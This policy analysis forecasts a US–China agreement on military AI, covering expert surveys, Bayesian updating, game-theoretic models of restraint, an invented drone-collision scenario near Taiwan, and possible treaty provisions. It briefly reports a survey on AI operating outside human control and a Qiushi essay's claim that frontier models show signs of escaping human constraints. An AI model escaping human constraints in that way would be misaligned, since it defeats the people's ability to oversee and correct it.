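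A serious accident is one way that could happen. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median LEAP expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If such an event occurs, the median expert gave even odds that it comes by 2035. Respondents most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. An accident involving the two navies would make a signed agreement much easier to justify at home, unless it started a war.

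The chance of an agreement will vary from year to year, partly because leaders like to have something to sign when they meet. Trump and Xi are due to hold four meetings in 2026, so a 3.4 percent chance for the year would mean less than 1 percent per meeting. The chance might be much lower than 3.4 percent in a year without a summit, and far higher in a year when a prepared text is waiting for signature.

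The forecast should also fall as time passes without an agreement. Suppose the 16 percent covers the five years from January 2026, with a constant chance of signing throughout. If the two governments sign nothing in 2026, the chance of an agreement in the remaining four years is about 13 percent. A forecaster who still says 16 percent in January 2027 has therefore become more optimistic.

### Why two medians may describe nobody

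The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, so a few extreme forecasts barely move it. But each date has its own median, and the forecaster in the middle for 2030 may be far from the middle for 2040.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2040 | Chance in 2031–2040 if nothing is signed by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 37% |
| B | 16% | 20% | 5% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Median | 16% | 40% | 20% |

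The medians are 16 and 40 percent, as in the expert estimates, but no forecaster in the table gives both figures. A thinks a deal needs time, perhaps because the two governments must first agree on definitions. B sees a brief opening while two leaders who enjoy summits are in office, and little chance afterwards. C is simply optimistic. Calculating the chance for the 2030s from the two medians gives 29 percent, whereas the middle forecaster in this group would say 20. The annual rates calculated above have the same weakness, and correcting them would require the experts' individual answers.

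Medians also don't show how much experts disagree. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked their respondents for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Tetlock and Karger found that about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from the uncertainty each expert expresses. If the same holds for forecasts of a US–China deal, the 16 percent could fall between the answers of people who consider the idea hopeless and those of people who expect a memorandum within a few years.

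Forecasts can also depend on which group is asked. For the serious accident described above, superforecasters gave a probability of 70 percent, experts 62 percent and the public 35 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. But those questions were about technology and business. On diplomacy, an AI researcher has no obvious advantage over a well-read member of the public, and a former arms control negotiator might forecast better than either.

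### How news should change the estimate

Readers can revise a forecast in light of new evidence by converting the probability into odds and multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if an agreement is coming, divided by its probability if none is. A probability of 16 percent means odds of 16 to 84. If, for illustration, the evidence is twice as probable when an agreement is coming, the odds become 32 to 84, and the new probability is 32 ÷ 116, or about 28 percent. Equally strong evidence against an agreement would reduce 16 percent to about 9 percent.

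A change in the 2030 estimate also changes the 2040 estimate, but by less. If the 2030 estimate rises to 28 percent and the chance for the following decade stays at 29 percent, the 2040 estimate rises from 40 to about 48 percent.

Choosing the ratio is much harder than the arithmetic. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military AI. Officials preparing a signed text might well say this, but so might officials who only wanted a summit to look productive. If the announcement would follow in 60 percent of the futures with a deal by 2030 and in 40 percent of those without one, the ratio is 1.5 and the estimate rises to 22 percent. But China did not confirm the claim, and neither government has reported the AI session due that month. If that silence is three-quarters as likely with a deal on the way as without one, the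 estimate drops back to about 18 percent. These inputs are guesses, and other people could defend different ones, but it is hard to find plausible numbers for which that month's events change the estimate much.

The incident channel announced in September and the Shenzhen understanding both reflect a friendlier period between the two presidents, so they are not independent evidence. Giving each a likelihood ratio of two and multiplying them would raise the experts' 16 percent to 43 percent by counting the same thaw twice. Updating on evidence the experts already had would also count it twice. The autumn summits are new evidence if the experts answered early in 2026, but if they answered in October, their 16 percent already reflects the Washington summit.

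Stronger evidence would be an event that rarely happens unless a deal is near. Suppose officials from both countries published a shared definition of human control over weapons. If that would happen in 30 percent of the futures with an agreement by 2030 and in 3 percent of the others, the likelihood ratio would be ten, and the estimate would rise from 16 to about 66 percent. Technical documents can therefore be more useful to a forecaster than friendly statements from the presidents.

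Panels of forecasters tend to change their forecasts slowly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* tracked 264 LEAP participants who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then rated it again nine months later. The experts' average rating rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and about three-quarters of all participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The Metaculus forecasts on an AI treaty also changed little between October 2024 and mid-2025, even though the first government dialogue on AI collapsed during that time. The forecast for 2030 fell from 20 to 19 percent, and the forecast for 2040 rose from 37 to 40 percent.

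### How accurate such forecasts have been

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, is one of the few studies to check probability forecasts about world politics decades after they were made. The forecasts were collected in 1988 and 1997 and analysed in 2022 and 2023. Specialists and generalists estimated the chance that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also declined faster with time.

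A plausible reason for the difference is that a nuclear weapons programme takes years and leaves traces, such as reactors and enrichment plants, that a specialist can follow. Borders often move when a state collapses, which is harder to foresee. In 1988, very few people expected the Soviet Union to disappear within four years. An agreement on military AI resembles both cases. Insiders, at least, can see working groups and draft definitions in advance. But the decision belongs to two leaders, one of whom leaves office in January 2029, and they could reach or abandon an agreement with little warning. We should therefore trust the estimate for 2030 more than the one for 2040, when we don't know who the two presidents will be.

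Tetlock's earlier and more discouraging book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that the predictions of 284 experts over nearly two decades were on average less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. For military AI, that rule means predicting no agreement each year, which has been correct so far. But it will miss the first agreement, if there is one, which is the only event that matters here. A probability of 3 or 4 percent a year is a sensible compromise because it stays close to the rule but allows for an agreement.

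Forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The set was small, and a reader of the institute's report noted that the model had solved just five problems. But the institute had found the same tendency on three older tests. If experts misjudge how quickly AI develops, their forecasts of an agreement rest partly on wrong assumptions about 2030. It is unclear whether correcting those assumptions would raise or lower the estimated chance of an agreement, because more capable weapons would make both governments more afraid of accidents but also less willing to give up an advantage.

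Many forecasts about US–China talks can't be scored because their wording is too vague. On 21 September 2026, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, advised readers to "expect little agreement" on AI when Trump and Xi met that week. The presidents then agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel but not on any formal text. Most people would probably call that "little agreement", but a supporter of the summit could disagree, and the forecast's wording wouldn't settle the dispute.

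A probability forecast can be scored once the outcome is known, but a single result is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If the two governments sign nothing by 2030, a forecast of 16 percent scores 0.026 and a forecast of 5 percent scores 0.0025. The 5 percent forecast would score better even if 16 percent had been the better judgement. It would take dozens of comparable questions to tell whether a forecaster was right to say 16 percent or should have said 25, and there are too few comparable agreements to provide them.

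Easy questions aren't much help in judging forecasters either. The Metaculus forecasters gave a treaty before 2025 about a 1 percent chance and scored 98 out of 100 when none appeared, but almost anybody would have done as well. With so little evidence of forecasters' accuracy, a gap of three percentage points between two forecasts for 2040 is too small to mean anything.

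## What each government would gain and lose by signing

Both governments have warned that military AI could start or widen a war by accident, and both are adopting it as fast as they can. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes a trade-off that both recognise: AI promises large military advantages but adds new dangers to a rivalry between nuclear powers. What each side would give up by signing depends on what the text restricts. Either could repeat the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons and give up very little, but a rule on armed drones could affect how well each would fight over Taiwan.

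### Washington: speed and Taiwan

Hegseth issued the Pentagon's current AI strategy in a memorandum on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it he calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". He wants the Pentagon to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also considers moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what their users intend.

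A memorandum of understanding with China would not be a statute either. If the Pentagon carried it out through internal rules, the board could in principle waive them.

A rule on human control would affect two of the strategy's seven lead projects. In Swarm Forge, combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled weapons. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Requiring a person at every step would defeat Agent Network's purpose, while requiring one only at the last step would leave most of the project unaffected.

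The strategy also requires AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the resulting conflict with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned against weapons that choose on their own whom to kill. An agreement with China would change what counts as lawful, and so what the Pentagon could ask of its suppliers, only if it were binding.

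Hegseth is also building a large organisation around autonomous weapons. In September he announced a command for autonomous warfare, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each service will add its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the work, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). American negotiators in 2027 or 2028 would therefore have to persuade the new command's leaders to accept limits on the weapons it was created to use.

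Taiwan is the main military reason for the hurry. Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States arms Taiwan and prepares to defend it, but has not promised to do so. An invasion fleet would have to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and large numbers of cheap drones could delay the fleet until American ships and aircraft arrived. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape". An earlier programme, Replicator, aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then.

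China would try to jam the radio links to such drones. A drone that needs a person's approval for each attack can't attack if its link fails, while one that picks its own targets can continue. An approval rule would therefore weaken the swarm when Taiwan needed it most. The same rule would bind China, but its forces would be fighting close to home and would have more ways to keep their links open. I expect the Pentagon would resist this clause more than any other.

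In return, Washington would learn something about China's military, which publishes little about its AI, and accidents near Taiwan might become less likely. Washington could also try to freeze the balance in military AI while it is ahead, but it does not seem to plan to. The War Department promised to "extend our lead in military AI deployment" in its press release on the strategy, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*.

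This lead is much larger in chips than in models. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in AI chips, according to AsiaOne. In *从技术变革到全球治理*, a Chinese commentary that emphasizes the country's progress, Zhou (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came fourth of 189 in an independent ranking. Neither comparison measures how well each military uses the technology it has.

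### Beijing: catching up and staying in control

AI is central both to the PLA's 2035 modernisation goal and to Xi's aim of making it "world-class" by the middle of the century. In a Tsinghua University report, Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), the Peking University security scholar Qi Haotian describes software that would merge intelligence from many sources, help commanders make decisions, and coordinate fire across the services. Much of this technology is to come from the civilian sector. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) explains that state-directed projects, competitions and procurement bring civilian advances into the armed forces, which then spread them through contracts and experiments.

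A freeze on weapons already in service would lock in the American lead over China, but a rule that slowed only the most advanced systems would give China time to catch up. Limits on testing would be unattractive to China because the PLA has to rely on exercises and trials. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so it cannot test its software in combat as US forces did in Iran.

China has more to fear on nuclear weapons because it has far fewer warheads than the United States. Qi worries that AI-enabled surveillance could let the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's missiles before launch. A government that doubted its missiles would survive might feel it had to "use it or lose it". Qi's remedy is a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China already has such a policy, but the United States has never adopted one, partly because it protects its allies by threatening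 to use nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States will therefore probably refuse the commitment that would help China most.

Beijing would give up little by agreeing to the principle of human control. Lonergan notes that China judges the dangers of AI by their effect on the regime and the Party as well as on international security. The Party insists on commanding the army, so it has its own reasons to keep software from making major decisions.

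Chip controls are Beijing's main complaint. The H200, from the second tier of Nvidia's AI chips, is the most advanced that China can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few, which he took as a sign that they were building their own supply. If he is right, offering more H200s would gain Washington little in a negotiation, and Beijing would ask for better chips or for the remote access that Washington restricted in November.

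A trade of chips for promises would also be lopsided, because Beijing could abandon its promises after the chips were delivered, and Washington couldn't take the chips back. The controls target chips for large models in data centres, so they have little direct effect on drones, which can run on much smaller models.

Official Chinese writing now links military AI to the risk of losing control of frontier models. On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing warns that autonomous platforms are entering service faster, that AI-enabled command systems shorten the time for decisions, and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing also writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and could even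 threaten human survival.

Qing then blames repeated export controls by "certain countries" for eroding trust between the great powers and delaying cooperation on controlling military AI. Qing advises starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and leaves limits on autonomous weapons to long-term dialogue. This order is a discouraging sign for a military agreement by 2030.

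The alarm in the Qiushi essay is new for such an authoritative journal. As recently as September, China had dismissed a week of Silicon Valley warnings that AI might destroy humanity as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the Qiushi passage the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet of that standing. But jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cautions that the passage may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The essay is better evidence that Chinese officials may now discuss the danger openly than that they will accept a limit.

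### A collision in the Taiwan Strait

An invented example shows the danger both sides share. In 2029, an American uncrewed patrol boat and a Chinese one are following each other through the strait. The Chinese boat's software misjudges a turn, the two collide, and the Chinese boat sinks.

Staff at the Chinese command centre know only that they have lost a boat and that the last image showed an American vessel approaching at speed. Their decision-support software was trained mostly on exercises in which a lost signal meant an attack, so it rates an attack as likely. As a sensible precaution, the duty officer orders jamming to protect the other boats.

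The jamming cuts the links between the remaining American boats and their operators. The boats then move closer together for defense, as they are programmed to do when they lose contact. On Chinese radar, they seem to be forming up for an attack.

Meanwhile, American software detects jamming, silent boats and moving Chinese ships, a pattern that matches the first hour of an invasion of Taiwan. It recommends dispersing aircraft and putting missile units on alert, and an officer agrees. Chinese satellites detect the aircraft leaving, and by 3:20 each side has real evidence that the other is preparing to fight.

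A person approved every military order in this story, so a promise of human control would not have prevented what happened. The officers had no reason to doubt the software's output. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua researcher, warns in the same report that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. Qi proposes a channel used only to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, leaving blame for later. A call at 3:05 might have stopped the sequence if the other side had answered and believed it.

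Real incidents involving drones are somewhat reassuring. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it within a week. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing people over an uncrewed aircraft would be disproportionate. Nobody dies when a drone is lost, which makes it easier for leaders not to retaliate. But leaders had hours or days to decide in those cases, whereas in the strait the dangerous moves come within twenty minutes, probably before anyone has woken either president.

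### How much trust restraint requires

Even if both governments want to avoid such a night, each may be afraid to hold back alone. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, said in an interview (Zhang, 2026, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*) that as long as one side chooses to be unconstrained, others have little reason to slow down by themselves.

In a simple game that models the problem, each government chooses either restraint, such as not fielding boats that fire without human approval, or pursuit, such as fielding them. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

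| | China restrains itself | China pursues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States pursues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments do best if both hold back, because they save money and avoid accidents. If only one pursues military AI, it gains an advantage but faces a frightened rival, so it scores 3 and the other scores 0. If both pursue it, each scores 2.

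Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains itself. The average payoffs are

Restraint: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

Pursuit: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Restraint has the higher average payoff when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, so *p*, the chance that the rival holds back, must be above two-thirds. A government that puts that chance at 60 percent would average 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from pursuit. It should therefore pursue, even though it thinks its rival will probably hold back and both would prefer mutual restraint.

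Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both governments hold back and one in which both go ahead, because each does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

Now change one payoff, the reward for pursuing alone.

| Payoff from pursuing alone | Trust needed for restraint to be better |
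|---|---|
| 3 | More than 67% |
| 3.5 | More than 80% |
| 4 | Never better, but equal at 100% |
| 5 | No level is enough |

With a payoff of 5 for pursuing alone, pursuit averages 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than restraint's average of 4*p* for every value of *p*. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would do better to pursue, since it would get 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had shown restraint. Both sides may pursue even if only one sees the payoffs this way. If China's payoff for pursuing alone were 5 and America's only 3, China would pursue, and an American government that understood this would do the same.

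The trust required also depends on how much a government would lose if it showed restraint and the other did not. If it could detect cheating early enough to recover some ground, so that the value of restraining itself alone rose from 0 to 1, it would need only 50 percent confidence that the other government would comply.

A signature is only weak evidence that a government will hold back. In the original game, a government that secretly plans to pursue gets 3 instead of 2 if the other holds back, so it would sign to encourage the other to do so. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out this weakness of promises in 1990 for games with the same structure. Suppose that Washington is initially 50 percent confident that China is sincere, and that China would sign 90 percent of the time if it were sincere and 60 percent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, a Chinese signature raises Washington's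 confidence to 60 percent, which is still too low. Steps that require a sacrifice, such as cancelling a weapon or admitting inspectors, would be more convincing.

Repetition can rescue restraint even in the harsher game. Suppose that the two governments choose every year, and that one cheat ends cooperation for good. Cheating gains 1 in the first year (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later year (2 instead of 4). If *d* is the value a government places on next year's payoff relative to this year's, restraint pays when

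2d ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 1

which holds for any *d* of at least one-third. Most governments care about the future more than that. The catch is that the other side has to notice the cheating, and there has to be a next year much like this one. A hidden advantage that decided a war over Taiwan in its first week would break both conditions.

These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody can measure the real ones, but they help in comparing possible clauses. A government that secretly handed nuclear launch decisions to software would gain very little and would frighten its own generals, so the reward for cheating is low and a ban would need only modest trust. Drones that can fight through jamming in the Taiwan Strait might be worth more than 4 to either side, and I doubt that any amount of goodwill between the presidents would secure a ban on them.

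### The argument over whether to sign at all

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and the physicist Michael Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that the United States should not seek an agreement. They believe China would cheat. In their view, American courts and officials would make the United States comply, while in China the Party would decide whether to do so. They see the same pattern in Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and in Soviet conduct during the Cold War.

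China would also benefit from a slowdown, the authors argue, because it is behind and could use the time to catch up. AI is also harder to count than missiles, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. The authors disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this last argument, from a conversation with one of them. They add that arms control kept the United States from learning about the weapons it had agreed to limit. By the same reasoning, a military that stops building drone swarms may also forget how to defeat them.

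Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler make the opposite case in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They wanted Trump to reaffirm the Lima pledge, let experts work out what it means in practice, and extend the talks to conventional weapons, covering incidents such as a collision between two countries' drone ships. They consider military AI the most tractable part of the AI agenda because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation, whereas their companies compete for the same customers and their political systems put them at odds on almost everything else.

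Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different agreements. Dodge and Hochberg make a strong case against limits on how advanced AI may become. Stokes and Remler defend talks and principles that would leave American weapons mostly as they are. The claim that China gains by slowing the leader does not apply to a pledge on nuclear launches, because such a pledge would not slow either country.

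Stokes and Remler respond to the fear that a deal would bind only the United States. They concede that China's record, including on a 2015 cybersecurity agreement, is a reason for vigilance. But they argue that Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without giving up capabilities. That was a safer assumption before Hegseth, in his memorandum, ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the drive for speed. Some critics think that talking leads to accommodation, and Stokes and Remler reply that a channel can also carry firm warnings. They add that China would take the blame if it walked out.

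Dodge and Hochberg would presumably answer that China joins such arrangements only when it expects a comparative advantage. They may be right about Beijing, but a deal would not necessarily harm Washington. Both sides can gain in the stag hunt, most obviously by avoiding an accidental war.

These opponents of a treaty would instead deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and expertise. Yet they also describe serious evasion of the current export controls. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. They see evasion as a reason to tighten export controls but to give up on treaties. They could defend this difference on the grounds that a treaty would restrict American forces even if China evaded it, while export controls do not restrict those forces. Still,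 the controls would not help an officer dealing with an incident in the strait.

Among the Chinese scholars in the Tsinghua report, Xiao argues that treating China only as a rival leaves too little room for work on shared risks. Qi thinks the two countries could "win the race but lose security", because each new deployment pushes the other side to match it. He does not expect either country to give up an advantage voluntarily, and he admits that recognising a common danger is not enough to overcome suspicion. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would rather deepen existing principles than rush into substantive military talks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic.

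Qi's report is less convincing where it compares the two countries' restraint at home. For the United States, it cites a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. For China, it cites position papers that urge all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent. A directive binds a country's own officers, and China has published no equivalent for the PLA. Beijing would give up little by publishing one, and doing so would answer part of Dodge and Hochberg's case.

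The critics are right about broad limits on AI but wrong about narrow military commitments. The main risk in a narrow deal is that Washington would concede too much. If it relaxed chip controls in return for a promise that required Beijing to give up nothing, Dodge and Hochberg's criticism would have merit.

### If AI advances faster

Faster progress would change several payoffs at once. If it made an arms race more dangerous for everyone, lowering the payoff from mutual pursuit from 2 to 1, each government would need to be only 50 percent confident of the other's restraint, instead of 67 percent, and a deal would become easier. But if faster progress also made it possible to win outright, raising the payoff from pursuing alone to 5, each government would do better to pursue even if it were certain of the other's restraint.

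*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), another CNAS report, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. It distinguishes four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. The second phase looks the worst for an agreement, because the leader would not want to stop just before reaching AGI and the other side would have strong reasons for sabotage or theft. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first, and to rehearse when it might intervene to stop China. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China. A government could do all of this at once, but Chinese officials who learned of the first two plans would have reason to distrust the diplomacy.

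CNAS doubts that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate. That country would still have to turn the technology into useful weapons or economic growth at an acceptable cost, and it might fail. If leaders believed this, they would see less reward in pursuing AGI alone, and restraint would be easier. Hegseth's strategy suggests that U.S. leaders don't believe it, as does Trump's remark, quoted by Lonergan, that "whoever wins AI wins".

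Fear of AI is growing in both capitals. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs, and the Qiushi essay had appeared four days earlier. But the two sides may not fear the same thing. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect AI to match humans but have not yet taken seriously the possibility that it could far surpass them. If Chinese officials think the same way, they may see advanced AI as a powerful tool that needs supervision, and see less reason to give anything up.

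The pace of technical change also makes an agreement harder to write. Qing complains in Qiushi that negotiating a single global standard can take years while the technology keeps changing. A definition of an autonomous weapon drafted in 2027 could be out of date by the time the two governments signed it. A rule about who decides on a nuclear launch would last longer, since it doesn't depend on how the software works.

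Faster AI progress probably makes a short text on nuclear decisions or accidents more likely and limits on conventional weapons less likely. Since a short text alone would count as an agreement, faster progress probably raises the forecast for 2030 slightly.

The 2030s are harder to judge. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key technologies will halve every five to ten years. As the American lead shrinks, Washington will have less to lose from mutual limits, but Beijing will also have less reason to want a slowdown.

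## The provisions an agreement could contain

An agreement on military AI could be anything from a shared glossary to a ban on a type of weapon. The fullest recent list of options comes from the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, in which Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief from 2021 to 2023, suggested eight steps for the two governments. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021) includes many of the same steps. Both lists consist mainly of confidence-building measures, and neither includes a general ban on autonomous weapons.

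### Words, warnings and tests

Shared terminology would require the least from both governments. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has already produced three reports on the meaning of AI terms. Kahl wants the governments to go further by listing the ways military AI can fail and defining which actions are dangerous. They could start with Sisson's scheme, which separates model errors that engineers can identify, model errors they can't, and signals distorted by nature. It also distinguishes disrupting the other side's equipment from destroying it, and deliberate acts from accidental or unauthorized ones. If a software fault made an American drone jam a Chinese radar, officers on both sides could record an "accidental disruption" while still arguing about who was to blame.

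The two sides would still have to decide which dangers to discuss first. The usual method is to multiply an event's probability by its severity, but Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua points out that there is too little data on real military AI failures to calculate the probability. Sun would start with systems close to deployment and keep monitoring the less mature ones. A glossary also wouldn't set any rules for soldiers, so by itself it would not count as an agreement on military AI. It would mostly help the people drafting the next text.

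The two governments promised a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 but have not said what counts as an incident. In the Tsinghua report by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian proposes a short standard message giving the time of the event, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who caused it, any signs of faked data, and what the sender is doing to contain the problem. Even a brief message would give each command centre more information than it would otherwise have. After a collision between two uncrewed boats, for example, the first message might state only that one boat had sunk, that the cause was unknown, and that the other boats had orders to hold their position.

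Rules for civilian AI would be a poor model for the channel. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, outlines a possible standard definition of a critical incident. The definition includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failures of biological safeguards, and behaviour outside intended limits. Only the last of these would clearly cover a drone that mistook one ship for another. The suggested reporting window of about 72 hours may suit a company, but it is too long for two navies that could be at war before it ends.

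Each message would also reveal a weakness, because reporting which system failed, and how, would help the rival make it fail again. The channel could also carry forged messages, so Kahl suggests that both sides promise not to use AI to fake or manipulate official communications, and agree on ways to verify text and voices. These commitments would not require either side to give up anything it could openly defend keeping.

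Exchanging testing practices would require more openness. Kahl envisions sharing the principles and paperwork each military uses to check AI in surveillance, command and weapons, but not the code. Qi would accept "limited and localized" sharing at some future date. An American officer who knew how the PLA tests its drones under jamming would be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack, but would also have a better idea of how to cause a malfunction. Kahl concedes that the transparency needed to build confidence can create security vulnerabilities, or the fear of them. China would give up more, since it publishes less about its testing now.

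In June 2026 Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks to American and allied troops if the revision shortened testing (Gallego 2026). If it does, the United States may have less to share with China, and American officials might not want to show Chinese officers the test results.

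Kahl also proposes advance notice of exercises with drone swarms, followed by a report on the safety lessons. This would be easy for a routine exercise on a test range but harder for China's large drills around Taiwan, which are partly meant to intimidate and which Beijing has sometimes announced only as they began.

### When uncrewed craft meet

The two militaries' 2014 memorandum on encounters between ships and aircraft was written when almost every vessel had a crew who could answer the radio. Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement on incidents between autonomous craft, modelled on the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972. They also suggest marking such craft so that others can recognise them, and keeping them out of agreed areas. Kahl would also require a person to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as air intercepts and shadowing at sea.

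A useful text would have to cover some dull practical matters:

- how close uncrewed craft may come to other vessels
- who answers when another ship calls one by radio
- what a craft does when it loses contact with its operator

The last of these provisions could prevent many misunderstandings. For example, if a navy had told its rival that its boats move closer together when they lose contact, the rival's radar operators would at least have an innocent explanation for what looks like an attack formation.

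In peacetime neither government gains much from a boat that can open fire without human approval. Because the rules would not apply to wartime operations, they would restrict the Pentagon far less than a general requirement for human approval. Marking is less attractive, because a visibly uncrewed craft is tempting to seize or sink when nobody will die.

Beijing's objection is more political. It sees American patrols close to its coast as the problem, and agreeing to rules for safe encounters could look like accepting the patrols. The rules would also not protect either side against a surprise attack, since an attacker could follow them until just before it struck. Even so, of all the provisions on the two lists, they probably offer the most safety relative to what each side would give up.

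### Nuclear command and control

A signed text on human control of nuclear use could repeat the Lima pledge in one sentence. Even a pledge that short addressed a real fear. R. David Edelman, writing for Brookings, recalls that around 2020 serious defence officials in each capital were nearly convinced that the other side was putting AI on or near "the button". Unofficial talks helped the two governments move from that suspicion to a shared pledge.

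Sun proposes a more detailed approach, in which experts from both sides would break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and look for the risks at each one. They might, for example, let AI sort satellite images, require a warning to have a second source that does not depend on AI, and forbid software from transmitting a launch order. Sun would not ban AI from these systems altogether, partly because it could have benefits.

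Sun also argues that each side should be able to show that its human control is real, since the person's role is often reduced to formal approval. This would be harder to agree on, because even discussing the steps involved would require each government to reveal something about how its nuclear forces work. China, with the smaller arsenal, depends more on secrecy to protect it.

Horowitz and Scharre propose a second nuclear rule, a ban on placing nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft such as drones. The ban would not cover ballistic missiles, although they also have no crew. Neither the United States nor China is known to have a nuclear-armed drone in service, so both would give up little by accepting the ban now. But Russia has been developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, and either government might hesitate to rule out a weapon that Russia intends to keep.

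Kahl's most demanding nuclear proposal is a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command and control. Each government would give up a way to blind its opponent or block a launch. China would probably gain more because it has more reason to fear a first strike. But an American president would also benefit from knowing that a sudden failure in a warning system was unlikely to be a Chinese attack.

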